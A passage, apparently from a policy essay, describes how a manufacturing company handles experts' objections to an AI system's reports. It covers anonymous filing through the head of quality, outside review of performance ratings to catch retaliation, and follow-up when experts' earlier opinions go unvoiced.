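The head of quality runs the procedure and can file an objection for someone who doesn't want to be named, but people will often guess who it was, because only a few people in a company this size know anything about heat treatment. The company therefore also needs a way to detect retaliation. For a year after a dispute, someone outside the department reads the expert's performance review, and the manager has to explain any lower rating with examples unrelated to the dispute. The company can't rely on statistics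 to detect retaliation, because the ratings of 15 or 20 people a year are too few to distinguish it from ordinary variation.

If nobody files an objection in the first three months, the head of quality should look at the opinions that experts recorded before they saw the AI's reports. If an expert wrote that the second plant couldn't take over but later said nothing about claim seven, he should ask her what changed her mind.
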